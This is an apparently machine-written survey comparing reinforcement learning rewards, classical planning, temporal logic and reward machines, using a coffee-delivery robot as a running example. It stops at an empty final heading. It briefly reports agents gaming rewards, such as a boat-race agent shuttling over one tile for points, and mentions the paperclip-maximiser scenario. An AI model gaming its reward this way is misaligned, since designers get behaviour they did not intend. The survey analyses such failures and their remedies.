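# Logic, planning and reinforcement learning: declarative approaches to sequential decisions under uncertainty

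## Two ways to describe a decision problem

Sequential decision making under uncertainty is the problem of choosing actions one after another when their outcomes depend partly on chance. Examples include controlling a warehouse robot, routing trucks and scheduling a telescope. In reinforcement learning, one of the main approaches, an agent receives a numerical reward after every step and learns by trial and error how to collect as much reward as possible. Automated planning is an older approach, which *Introduction to AI Planning* (Aiello and Georgievski, 2024) traces to work on a wheeled robot in about 1966. In planning, people describe the world, the effects of each action and the goal in a formal language, and a program searches for actions that achieve the goal. Temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli brought into computer science in 1977 to verify programs, adds precise ways to state what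 should happen over time.

A small task shows how these descriptions differ. A robot on a 10 by 10 office grid must fetch coffee and take it to the office without ever stepping on a plant. Each run of the task, called an episode, ends at delivery. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) uses almost the same task. Its agent moves in the four compass directions, picks up coffee by entering the right cell, delivers it by entering the office, and breaks any decoration it steps on. The survey *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 2011) also uses an office robot with coffee orders as a running example. The task here borrows its rule that a move takes the robot to the next cell 90% of the time and leaves it in place the other 10%.

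### The task as a reward problem

The standard model behind reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another, a reward function and a discount factor.

A state describes the situation at one moment. An MDP rests on the Markov assumption, under which the past doesn't help predict the next state or the reward once the present state is known. If the coffee robot's state is only its cell, which gives 100 states, the assumption fails, because whether entering the office counts as a delivery depends on whether the robot has already been at the coffee machine. Boutilier and colleagues point out that the Markov property belongs to the model rather than the system, so a modeller can often restore it by adding information to the state. For the robot, it is enough to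 add one bit recording whether it has coffee, which doubles the number of states to 200.

The actions are up, down, left and right. The transition probability p(s′ | s, a) is the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. The robot moves to the neighbouring cell with probability 0.9 and stays put with probability 0.1, unless a wall is in the way, in which case it always stays put. The reward function r(s, a, s′) assigns a number to each step. A sensible first choice is 1 for entering the office with coffee, −1 for entering a plant's cell and 0 for everything else. This is a Markov reward because it depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. If the state were only the robot's cell, the reward for entering the office with coffee would be history-dependent.

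A policy π(a | s) is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. To compare policies one needs a single figure for a whole run, and the usual choice is the discounted return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ, normally a little below 1, shrinks later rewards. The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state, and an optimal policy has the highest possible value in every state. If γ = 0.9 and no moves fail, delivery on the tenth step is worth 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, at the start, while delivery on the fourteenth is worth about 0.25. Discounting therefore favors faster delivery, even though the English description of the task sets no deadline.

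It also makes the size of the penalty matter. Suppose that the ten-step route crosses a plant on its fifth step and the fourteen-step route goes round it. With a penalty of 1, the short cut is worth 0.39 − 0.66 = −0.27, so the robot takes the long way. With a penalty of 0.1, the short cut is worth about 0.32 and the clean route about 0.25, so the optimal policy crosses the plant on every run. The reward function penalizes crossing a plant rather than forbidding it, so the designer has to set the penalty high enough to prevent it. Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, see a general problem here: writing rewards by hand mixes two jobs, stating what the agent should accomplish and choosing numbers that will help it learn.

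### Learning and planning

Q-learning is a simple algorithm for finding a good policy when the transition probabilities are unknown. It keeps a table with one entry q(s, a) for every pair of state and action, which makes 800 entries for the coffee robot. Each entry estimates the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. Most of the time the robot picks the action with the highest entry, and now and then, with a small probability ε, it picks one at random, so that it keeps exploring. After every step it corrects one entry:

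q(s, a) ← q(s, a) + α · ( r + γ · max q(s′, a′) − q(s, a) )

The maximum is over the actions a′ available to the robot in the next state. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new evidence. If s′ ends the episode, there is no future reward to count, so the term with the maximum is zero.

Let α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. The robot has its coffee and is two cells to the left of the office. It moves right successfully and receives a reward of 0. The table holds 0.2 for this state and action, and the best entry for the cell next to the office is 0.8. The new evidence is therefore 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, which is 0.52 above the old estimate. Half of that difference is 0.26, so the entry becomes 0.46. On the next step the robot enters the office, receives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and the entry for that move rises from 0.8 to 0.9. The next time the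 robot makes the earlier move, the evidence will be 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and the entry will rise from 0.46 to 0.635. In this way, the effect of the delivery reward spreads back from the office one cell at a time.

Toro Icarte and colleagues note that the table settles on an optimal policy in the limit if the robot tries every action in every state infinitely often. The proof also needs a learning rate that shrinks at a suitable pace. Large problems have too many states for a table, so practitioners train a neural network to estimate the entries, but they then lose the guarantee of reaching an optimal policy.

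The robot never uses the 90% probability of a successful move in this process, and this separates learning from planning. In the setting that Jothimurugan and colleagues describe, the learner knows which states and actions exist but can observe transitions only through a simulator or the real machine, which it can reset and then step forward one action at a time. A planner knows the probabilities and can calculate with them. Write v for the value of standing next to the office with coffee under the best policy. Moving right delivers with probability 0.9 and otherwise wastes a step, so v = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 × v, which gives v ≈ 0.99. The same reasoning one cell further out gives 0.88. The planner gets these values before the robot moves, whereas a learner has to approach them by averaging over many successful and failed moves. Alechina and Logan, in *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning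 and Temporal Logic*, add that the agent will also try unsafe actions during learning. That is harmless in simulation but may not be in a real office.

Whether the transitions are known is separate from how the task is stated. The planner in the last paragraph maximised a reward, and a learner can equally pursue a goal written as a formula.

### The task in a formal language

A declarative description starts with a vocabulary of propositions, which are yes-or-no facts about a state. The coffee task needs only three: coffee (the robot is at the machine), office (it is at the office) and plant (it is on a plant). At each step, a labelling function returns the set of propositions that are true. Toro Icarte and colleagues define this function over the state, the action and the next state, but on this grid its output depends only on the cell the robot ends up in: {coffee} for the machine's cell,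 {office} for the office, {plant} for a plant, and the empty set ∅ everywhere else.

A run of the robot produces a sequence of such sets, called a trace. For a very similar errand, *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (2022) gives the successful trace as ∅, {coffee}, ∅, ∅, {office}, with a reward of 1 at the last step and 0 before it. The trace does not record which of the hundred cells the robot is in, which is both the attraction of the method and its main risk. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026), which still uses the coffee task, states that the labels must preserve enough of the history to determine the reward and the end of the episode. If the robot cannot distinguish a plant from a chair in its camera images, no formula over these three propositions can ensure that it avoids the plants.

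Planning calls for statements about actions too. The classic format comes from STRIPS, a planner that the Stanford Research Institute built in 1971 for its robot Shakey. An action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, a list of facts that it adds, and a list of facts that it deletes. Writing a state as the set of facts true in it, *Differentiable Learning of Lifted Action Schemas for Classical Planning* (2026) gives the result of an action as

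s′ = (s \ Del) ∪ Add

In words: strike out the deleted facts, put in the added ones, and leave everything else as it was. PDDL, the standard planning language of today, keeps the idea in a richer notation. Its actions have four components, which *Embodied Agent Interface* (2024) lists as a name, parameters, a precondition and an effect. One such definition covers every move the coffee robot can make:

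```
(:action move
  :parameters (?from ?to)
  :precondition (and (at ?from) (adjacent ?from ?to))
  :effect (and (at ?to)
               (not (at ?from))
               (when (machine ?to) (has-coffee))))
```

The names with question marks are variables, and filling in actual cells yields 360 concrete moves on a 10 by 10 grid. If b is the machine's cell and a is a cell beside it, the move from a to b requires that the robot is at a and the two cells are adjacent. The move deletes at(a) and adds at(b) and has-coffee. Using variables saves more writing as the problem grows. Aiello and Georgievski calculate that a single "load" action has 45 million instances with 250 trucks, 250 containers and 720 locations.

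This action model leaves out the 10% chance of failure and the ban on driving over plants. It has no chance of failure because classical planning assumes that every action has exactly one outcome and that nothing changes except through the agent's actions. Boutilier and colleagues therefore treat classical planning as a special case of the MDP, and richer planning languages add the probabilities back. The ban belongs in the objective, because the action model describes what the robot can do, and the robot can drive over a plant.

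### Stating the goal over time

A STRIPS goal is a set of facts that must hold at the end, such as being at the office with coffee. Keeping off the plants is a condition on the whole journey, so a description of the final state cannot express it. Linear temporal logic (LTL) can express it, because LTL formulas are true or false of entire traces. Every proposition is a formula. If φ and ψ are formulas, so are ¬φ (not), φ ∧ ψ (and), X φ (next), F φ (eventually), G φ (always) and φ U ψ (until). F φ is an abbreviation for "true U φ", and G φ is an abbreviation for ¬F¬φ, which means that φ never fails.

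Standard LTL describes infinite traces. The coffee episode ends, and LTLf, a version of LTL with the same syntax, covers such finite traces. De Giacomo and Vardi define its semantics position by position in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*. The two versions compare as follows.

| Formula | True at position i of an infinite trace (LTL) | True at position i of a finite trace (LTLf) |
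|---|---|---|
| p | p is in the set at i | the same |
| X φ | φ holds at i + 1 | i is not the last position, and φ holds at i + 1 |
| F φ | φ holds at i or at some later position | the same, no later than the last position |
| G φ | φ holds at i and at every later position | φ holds at every position from i to the last |
| φ U ψ | ψ holds at some j ≥ i, and φ holds at every position from i up to but not including j | the same, with j no later than the last position |

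A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at its first position, which by convention has the number 0.

Alechina and Logan use "until" to help correct an agent's behavior in a toy boat race. The agent earned 3 points whenever it entered an arrow tile in the direction of the arrow, and it learned to shuttle back and forth over a single tile instead of sailing the course. Part of their remedy is the formula G(up → X(¬up U right)), where → means "if … then". After touching the "up" tile, the boat may not touch it again until it has reached the "right" tile.

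The last position of a finite trace has no next position, so X φ is false there whatever φ is. Some authors therefore add a weak "next" that is true there, and *LeanLTL* (2025) keeps both operators under separate names. Nested operators can also lose their usual meaning. On an infinite trace, G F office requires the robot to visit the office infinitely often, as on a patrol. De Giacomo and Vardi show that on a finite trace the same formula only requires the robot to be at the office at the last position.

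The coffee task is now one line:

F(coffee ∧ F office) ∧ G ¬plant

At some point the robot is at the machine, it eventually reaches the office from there, and it is never on a plant. In the trace ∅, {coffee}, ∅, ∅, {office}, with positions 0 to 4, the proposition office is true at position 4, so F office is true at position 1. Since coffee is also true at position 1, coffee ∧ F office holds there, and F(coffee ∧ F office) holds at position 0. No set contains plant, so G ¬plant holds too, and the trace satisfies the formula.

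Now take the trace ∅, {coffee}, {plant}, {office}. The first half of the formula is true for the same reason as before. But ¬plant is false at position 2, so G ¬plant is false at position 0 and the whole formula fails, even though the coffee reached the office a step sooner. Nothing else in a trace can make up for a trampled plant. Speed doesn't affect whether a trace satisfies the formula either, so a trace with a thousand empty sets between the machine and the office satisfies it just as well as the short one.

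A learner can try to satisfy this formula directly. Jothimurugan and colleagues score each run 1 if it satisfies the formula and 0 if it does not, and define the problem as finding the policy most likely to score 1. The transitions are unknown, as in learning from rewards. The same language can also express action models. De Giacomo and Vardi translate each STRIPS action into LTLf formulas for its preconditions, its effects and the facts it leaves unchanged. They then add the starting facts and the goal, and show that a plan exists exactly when some finite trace satisfies all of these.

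### Automata

To use such a formula step by step, an agent has to track how much of it the run so far has fulfilled. It can do this with an automaton, a machine with a finite number of states that starts in one of them and reads the trace one set at a time. After each set, it moves to a new state or stays where it is, according to a fixed table. Four states are enough for the coffee formula: "no coffee yet", "coffee fetched", "delivered" and "failed". The set {coffee} leads from "no coffee yet" to "coffee fetched", {office} leads from there to "delivered", and {plant} leads from any state to "failed", which the automaton can't leave. Every other set leaves the state unchanged. A trace satisfies the formula exactly when the automaton finishes in "delivered". On the second trace above, it moves from "no coffee yet" to "coffee fetched", then to "failed" at the plant, and stays there when the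 robot enters the office.

The distinction between "no coffee yet" and "coffee fetched" is the same bit that the modeller had to add to the MDP by hand. Tracking the robot's cell and the automaton's state together makes the history-dependent goal Markov again. Most learning from temporal logic is based on this product construction. A reward machine, introduced by Toro Icarte and colleagues, is an automaton that also outputs rewards. Theirs for the coffee task gives a reward of 1 for a delivery and ends the episode with no reward as soon as the robot breaks a decoration. Every LTLf formula has an equivalent automaton, but De Giacomo and Vardi give simple properties that an automaton can check and no LTLf formula can state, for instance that the trace has an even number of positions.

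### Four views and what divides them

Researchers broadly agree on these definitions but disagree about which description to use when building an agent. Some think a reward is enough, because a sufficiently good learner given the right numbers will learn the behaviour, including whatever memory the behaviour needs. Others would state goals in temporal logic and use the coffee formula's automaton to generate the learner's rewards. Advocates of planning want the agent to search a declared action model, so that a new errand requires a new goal but no new training. Still others would let the robot learn by any method, provided that a verified shield checks the policy's actions before they reach the motors. Engineers compute the shield from a safety specification and a model, and it blocks the step onto the plant before the robot takes it.

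The views overlap in practice, since a designer could put a shield around a policy trained on a formula. Proofs and experiments can at least partly answer the questions on which the views conflict. The most basic is whether a reward function can express everything that a formula can. If a formula does express the goal, it remains open whether an agent can learn to satisfy it with any guarantee after a limited number of trials, and whether having the formula speeds up training or makes the agent easier to redirect to another task. All of this assumes that the formula means what its author intended, which is an empirical question about people. It also assumes that someone or something has supplied a labelling function and, for planners, an action model. The newest dispute is over whether large pretrained models, which take instructions in ordinary language and write plans themselves, can replace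 symbolic planners altogether.

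## The view that a reward is enough

Supporters of this view would specify only the reward and leave everything else, including planning, to learning. Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, stated the premise in 2004 as the reward hypothesis. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) quotes his claim that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" comes down to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives over time. If he is right, a designer never needs a separate logical language for goals, because some reward can express any goal that a formula can.

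Sutton and three colleagues at DeepMind later made a bolder claim, about abilities rather than goals. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) suggests that perception, memory, language and social skill all arise because an agent needs them to collect reward in a complicated world. A squirrel that only minimises hunger must still recognise good nuts, remember where it hid them and mislead thieves. Sutton and his colleagues accept that a designer could induce almost any behaviour with a tailored reward, but they claim that simple rewards are enough. An agent that earns 1 point for each round pebble it collects might have to learn about tides, drive vehicles, persuade people to help and eventually found a pebble company.

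Silver and colleagues' main evidence is AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. Earlier researchers had split Go into openings, shape, tactics and endgames, each with its own objective. AlphaZero received 0 until the last move and then 1 for a win or −1 for a loss, yet it discovered new openings and learned to balance territory against influence. But Go has an unambiguous winner, and a computer can play millions of games quickly. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that their examples are much narrower than the natural world, and they don't guarantee how much experience an agent would need. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) argues that the reward-is-enough hypothesis is almost too vague to mean anything. This criticism is partly fair, since nearly anything a squirrel does can be described afterwards as maximising something. The reward-is-enough hypothesis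 is harder to define precisely than the reward hypothesis.

### Which preferences a reward can capture

Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions. Because outcomes depend partly on chance, the preferences must also cover lotteries over histories. A ≽ B means that a person finds lottery A at least as good as lottery B, and pA + (1 − p)B is the lottery that gives A with probability p and B otherwise. The theorem needs five axioms.

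| Axiom | What it requires | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | A ≽ B or B ≽ A, for every A and B | Options that a person cannot compare at all |
| Transitivity | If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C | Preferences that run in a circle |
| Independence | A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C, for every C and every p between 0 and 1 | Caps on the overall level of risk |
| Continuity | If A ≽ B ≽ C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B | Absolute priorities |
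| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting a step t in front of both A and B multiplies the strength of the preference between them by γ(t), a number from 0 to 1 | Early steps that create, reverse or strengthen a preference about what follows |

The first two axioms are hard to object to, apart from cases such as justice and mercy, which some philosophers consider incomparable. Independence and continuity exclude goals that sound reasonable. Suppose an office manager wants fast deliveries but accepts at most a 10% chance of a broken plant. She prefers the clean fourteen-step route to the ten-step route across the plant. But she would rather have a lottery with a 10% chance of the ten-step route and a 90% chance of the clean route than the clean route for certain. The lottery stays within her limit and is faster on average. Together, these two preferences violate independence. Bowling and colleagues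 find the same conflict in constrained MDPs, where an agent maximises one reward while keeping the expected total of another within a limit.

A stricter manager might decide that no gain in speed justifies any risk to a plant. She ranks a clean ten-step run first, a clean fourteen-step run second and a run that breaks a plant last. Her preferences violate continuity because no mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. A mixture with any chance of a broken plant is worse, and a mixture with no such chance is just the ten-step run, which is better.

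John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that preferences satisfy the first four axioms exactly when there is a utility function u, which gives each history a number, such that people rank lotteries by expected utility. A reward follows immediately: pay the agent the change in u at each step. That reward may depend on the entire history, however. The fifth axiom makes it Markov, which here means that it depends only on the latest observation and action. In terms of utility, the axiom is

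u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) · (u(A) − u(B))

where t·A is A with the step t in front. Now let B be the empty history, which has utility 0, and write r(t) for the utility of the step t on its own. The equation becomes

u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(A)

This is the discounted return with a discount that can vary from step to step. A constant γ below 1 gives the usual discounting, a γ of 1 gives total or average reward, and a γ of 0 ends an episode. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when such an r and γ exist. The preferences therefore determine both the discount and, up to a positive scale factor, the reward.

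The coffee task fails the fifth axiom if the robot observes only its cell. Without coffee, entering the office is worth no more than staying in the corridor. After a visit to the machine, entering is worth more, and no multiplier turns a difference of zero into a positive one. Adding the coffee bit to the observation solves the problem, and Bowling and colleagues recommend a similar remedy for some goals that involve risk. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) and Skalse and Abate's *The Reward Hypothesis is False* give other tasks that no Markov reward expresses.

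Psychologists have shown that people often break the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that how people behave is separate from how they might state a goal. That reply works for careless choices, but the two managers chose their rules on purpose. A defender of the hypothesis has to persuade them that the rules are mistaken or find a reward that matches their rules closely enough.

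### The argument from scale

The case for learning everything except the goal rests mostly on history. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues that computation keeps getting cheaper, so methods that improve with more computation eventually overtake methods built on human knowledge of a subject. In 1997, a chess program that relied on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. About twenty years later, programs that combined search with learning from self-play succeeded at Go. Statistical methods outperformed speech recognition systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and neural networks replaced hand-designed edge detectors in computer vision.

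Sutton accepts that built-in knowledge helps in the short run, but he thinks that in the long run it stops helping and hinders progress, partly because it takes researchers' time away from general methods. He would leave out even basic notions such as space and objects, which make up almost all of the PDDL description of the coffee robot's move.

But he recommends two general methods, learning and search, and a planner is a search program. His argument counts against writing the action model by hand, not against planning. The chess and Go programs also searched with exact rules that people had supplied, so their victories don't show that a program can do without a declared model.

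In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) extend the argument to large language models. They think high-quality human text is running out and a system trained to imitate people cannot go far beyond what people know. In their view, future agents should learn from the consequences of their own actions over months or years, with rewards taken from measurements such as exam results or carbon dioxide levels. Silver has since left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, and the blog post *Era of Experience* (2026) links the company to this programme.

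One of their examples is AlphaProof, a program that proves theorems. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs and generated 100 million more by interacting with a formal proof system. This supports learning from experience, but it also shows the value of a formal language, because the proof system has exact rules and can check each proof without a human judge.

### Planning with a learned model

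Someone who favours declared models can object that an agent can't look ahead without knowing what its actions do. MuZero is the strongest answer. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built it so that it learns a model and then searches that model. It uses three functions, which the training adjusts together:

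s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ)

(rᵏ, sᵏ) = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

(pᵏ, vᵏ) = f(sᵏ)

The function h turns the observations so far, such as images of a game screen, into a hidden state s⁰, which is an array of numbers. The function g takes a hidden state and a possible action and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. The function f produces a policy p and a value v from any hidden state.

MuZero chooses moves using Monte Carlo tree search. It starts from s⁰ and applies g repeatedly to build a tree of possible futures, using p and v to decide which branches to explore further. It then picks a real action with probability proportional to how often the search visited it. The search ran 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari games.

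To train its model, MuZero takes a stretch of recorded play and runs the model forward five steps with the actions taken in it. It adjusts the predicted rewards towards the observed ones and the predicted policy towards the one the search produced. The target for the predicted value is the final result in board games, and in Atari it is the sum of the next few discounted rewards plus the search's estimate of what follows. Nobody writes propositions, preconditions or effects for the model, and its hidden state doesn't have to match the board or contain enough information to redraw the screen.

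MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi without being given the rules, and slightly exceeded it in Go. On 57 Atari games its median score was about 20 times that of human testers, and it beat R2D2, the best earlier model-free learner, on 42 of them. When the researchers replaced its training objective with Q-learning and removed the search, the program learned Ms. Pac-Man more slowly and reached a much lower score. These results are good evidence that planning can work without human-written symbols.

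These results have limits that matter for the coffee robot. In this version g predicts a single next state, so the model can't branch on whether a move succeeds or fails. The paper leaves random transitions to later work. Search also helped less in Atari than in Go, with little gain beyond about 100 simulations, perhaps because the learned model was less accurate. The full Atari results took 20 billion frames of play, although a version designed to learn from less data reached a median of about seven times the human score with 200 million.

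Such an agent is also harder to redirect, because its hidden state only needs to hold what helps to predict rewards, values and policies. If the manager trains the robot only on deliveries, the hidden state need not represent harmless-looking plants, and the robot would need new training if the manager later banned it from touching them. A planner whose action model already includes the plants would need only a new goal.

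### One number or several

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, agree that agents should maximise reward but argue that the reward should be a vector, with one number for each objective, rather than a single number. A designer can combine the numbers in a weighted sum, but this rules out some compromises. For example, three routes might score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) for speed and safety. If the two weights add up to 1, the balanced route always scores 4 and the better of the other two scores at least 5, so no choice of weights selects the balanced route, even if the designer prefers it.

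A defender can answer that the reward need not be a weighted sum. The designer could set the reward at the end of each run to the lower of the two scores, which gives the balanced route 4 and the others 0. The reward is still one number, though the state must now include both running scores. This works if the manager wants balance within every run. If she wants average speed and average safety to balance over many runs, her preference breaks the independence axiom, and no single reward can represent it.

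Vamplew and colleagues also point out that no single number can represent a lexicographic ordering, such as the stricter manager's, in which one objective has absolute priority over another. A defender can reply that the manager needs only the right behaviour, which a large enough penalty will produce. In the earlier example, if moves never fail, any plant penalty above about 0.2 makes the clean route optimal. But the designer has to know the length of both routes to calculate that threshold, and moving the furniture can change it.

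Their most practical objection is that a single reward makes it harder to adapt when goals change. An agent that receives separate signals can learn policies for several possible trade-offs at once and switch when the user's priorities change, which is harder for an agent that has only seen the total. Silver and Sutton's later proposal partly addresses this objection. It uses a neural network that takes the user's request and combines suitable measurements into a reward, for example heart rate, sleep and steps for "improve my fitness". The user's feedback is then used to adjust the network. The agent still maximises one number, but the measurements stay separate until the network combines them.

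The two sides are closer on intelligence in general. Vamplew and colleagues accept that a single reward is enough for an agent to acquire knowledge and to imitate others, but they argue that animals have several drives, such as hunger and pain, that no single signal in the brain combines. Silver and colleagues can reply that reproductive success is the one reward behind those drives. Vamplew and colleagues grant that evolution has a single objective, but they see no reason to wait for an agent to develop separate drives when engineers could build them in.

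### Choosing the reward

The view is much less helpful for writing the reward. Bowling and colleagues provide an algorithm that constructs a reward from preferences, but someone must first supply preferences that satisfy the axioms. Silver and colleagues argue that many rewards could produce intelligence, but a designer still wouldn't know which one would produce an agent that people want. Vamplew and colleagues note that the pebble collector closely resembles a well-known thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine uses up all available resources to make paperclips. Even in simple systems, agents find ways to earn reward without doing what the designer intended.

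The difficulty also appears in ordinary engineering. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) describes training agents to search for information and then answer questions. The reward is the quality of the answer, from 0 to 1, plus 0.25 times a measure of progress in finding the right material. With this weight, a perfect answer always scores higher than a worthless one, but a worse answer can still outscore a better one when their quality is closer. An answer of quality 0.7 with no progress scores 0.70, while an answer of quality 0.5 with full progress scores 0.75. Before choosing the weight, the researchers tried several values on saved runs, including a main sample of 3,840, and measured how often the bonus reversed the ranking by answer quality.

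Silver and Sutton concede that reinforcement learning earlier succeeded on closed problems with precise rewards, whereas real problems have many rewards that seem ill-defined. They expect people to correct a bad reward gradually, much as people revise the targets they set for each other. In the coffee task, this would mean raising the penalty for breaking plants after the robot has broken a few. Silver and Sutton also admit that people have fewer opportunities to intervene when agents act alone for long periods, and that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

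## The view that goals belong in temporal logic

A manager who wants no broken plants can state her rule in one sentence, without choosing a penalty. Supporters of temporal logic would let her write the rule as a formula and have a program compute the reward from it. The formula defines what she wants, and the reward only serves to train the robot. Sheila McIlraith and Rodrigo Toro Icarte in Toronto, Giuseppe De Giacomo in Rome, Ronen Brafman in Israel, and Rajeev Alur, a co-author of Jothimurugan's, have developed versions of this view.

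Toro Icarte and colleagues argue that in practice somebody has to program the reward function, because a robot can sense walls but not reward. Designers can reasonably assume that the learner doesn't know the transition probabilities, but they have less reason to hide a function they wrote themselves. A learner that can inspect the function can see that a coffee errand has two stages and use this to learn faster.

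### Rewards that depend on history

Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove began this line of work in 1996 with *Rewarding Behaviors*. In their example, a robot should earn a reward for delivering coffee only if someone asked for it, so the reward depends on the past. They point out that it takes skill to find a small set of extra state variables that makes such a reward Markov, and they wanted a program to find the variables instead.

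They attach numbers to formulas in a temporal logic of the past, with operators such as "previously", "once" and "since". At each step, the agent earns the numbers attached to all the formulas that are true of the run so far. They chose past operators because a reward should depend only on what has already happened. To write the formula, the designer must also decide what "reward the agent for G" means.

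| Formula, in words | When the agent earns the reward |
|---|---|
| G is true now | At every step at which G is true, so it pays to keep G true |
| G is true now and never was before | Only at the first success |
| G is true now or was true earlier | At every step from the first success on |
| G is true now but was not in the last k steps | At most once every k steps |
| G is true now, and command C came within the last k steps | Only for a prompt response to the command |

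Several formulas together can reward faster responses. For example, three formulas could give rewards r₁, r₂ and r₃ for a response within one, two and three steps respectively. A response after one step would then earn r₁ + r₂ + r₃, a response after two steps would earn r₂ + r₃, and a response after three steps would earn only r₃.

To find a policy, Bacchus and colleagues label each state with a formula that summarises the relevant past. Suppose the reward requires that Q is true now and P was true two steps ago. These two propositions give four ordinary states. In the two where Q is false, the label needs to record only whether P was true one step ago, which gives two versions of each. In the two where Q is true, it must also record whether P was true two steps ago, which gives four versions of each. The enlarged MDP has 12 states and Markov rewards, and Bacchus and colleagues prove that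 an optimal policy for it is also optimal for the original problem.

Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi (2018), in *LTLf/LDLf Non-Markovian Rewards*, rebuilt this approach on the newer logics of finite traces. Their designer lists pairs of a formula φᵢ and a number rᵢ, and the reward after a partial trace π is the sum of the numbers whose formulas π satisfies:

R(π) = Σ rᵢ, over all i with π ⊨ φᵢ

Their two logics are LTLf and linear dynamic logic on finite traces (LDLf), which adds regular expressions, patterns built from sequence, choice and repetition. The formula ⟨ρ⟩φ is true if some stretch of the trace, starting at the current position, matches the pattern ρ and φ is true where the stretch ends. For example, ⟨(true; true)\*⟩end is true of exactly the traces with an even number of positions, a property that LTLf can't express. LDLf formulas can also be much shorter. Brafman and colleagues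 describe a physician who repeatedly checks a patient (a) and updates the record (b), and who uploads the records (c) now and then and always at the end. In LDLf this is ⟨((a; b)\*; c)\*⟩end, whereas the LTLf version joins five conditions. The worst-case complexity of computing with LDLf formulas is no higher than with LTLf formulas.

### The coffee task step by step

The coffee robot shows why the method needs more than the 100 cells. In a corridor of three cells, with the coffee machine at the left end and the office at the right, a robot that starts in the middle without coffee should go left, then go right when it returns to the middle. A policy that depends only on the cell has to treat both visits alike, and the robot never delivers if it always goes the same way from the middle. The best such policy chooses left or right there with equal probability, which is worth about 0.57 if γ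 = 0.9 and no moves fail. A robot that keeps track of whether it has coffee delivers on the third step, which is worth 0.81.

One way to build an automaton for the goal F(coffee ∧ F office) ∧ G ¬plant is to rewrite the formula after each label so that it describes what remains to be done. F φ is true now if φ is true now or F φ is true at the next step. G φ is true now if φ is true now and G φ is true at the next step. After the label {coffee}, F(coffee ∧ F office) shrinks to F office. After {plant}, the whole formula becomes false. Only four different formulas can appear, and they are the states of the automaton.

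| State | What remains | After ∅ | After {coffee} | After {office} | After {plant} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No coffee | F(coffee ∧ F office) ∧ G ¬plant | No coffee | Carrying | No coffee | Failed |
| Carrying | F office ∧ G ¬plant | Carrying | Carrying | Delivered | Failed |
| Delivered | G ¬plant | Delivered | Delivered | Delivered | Failed |
| Failed | false | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |

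The automaton still has a transition from "delivered" to "failed", but the episode ends at delivery, so the robot cannot break a plant afterwards.

**Forming the product.** Each state of the product MDP pairs a cell s with an automaton state u, so there are 100 × 4 = 400 pairs. If δ is the automaton's transition function and L(s′) is the label of the new cell, the probabilities are

p′(⟨s′, u′⟩ | ⟨s, u⟩, a) = p(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δ(u, L(s′)), and 0 otherwise

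If the robot has no coffee and moves right towards the machine in the next cell, it reaches the machine's cell in the state "carrying" with probability 0.9. With probability 0.1 it stays where it is, in the state "no coffee". The automaton's transitions are deterministic.

The robot receives a reward of 1 when the automaton enters "delivered" and 0 otherwise, and the episode ends in "delivered" or "failed". Nobody has to tune a penalty for crossing the plant. If no moves fail, the ten-step route across the plant now has a return of 0, while the fourteen-step route around it has a discounted return of 0.25, so the robot goes around.

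Q-learning works as before, with one table entry q(⟨s, u⟩, a) for each pair and action. The robot acts only in the 200 pairs whose automaton state is "no coffee" or "carrying", so it needs 800 entries. The MDP with a hand-added coffee bit needs the same number, but here the translation produced the bit automatically.

The discount can still favour a policy that is less likely to satisfy the formula. Suppose the ten-step route runs so close to a plant that the robot breaks it on 20% of runs. The route is then worth 0.8 × 0.39 = 0.31, which is more than the longer route's 0.25, so the robot prefers it even though the longer route always satisfies the formula. Without discounting, this problem disappears. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026) prove in *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* that a reward of 1 at the end of a successful episode,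 and 0 otherwise, has an expected value equal to the probability of satisfying the formula. In *Lecture 2* of their course, Alechina and Logan suggest a reward of −∞ for a violation. This excludes every policy that might break a plant, as long as a safe policy exists. But if every route that could deliver carries some risk, they are all worth −∞ and the learner can't rank them. Goals without an end, such as a permanent patrol, raise harder problems with discounting.

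### How large automata can grow

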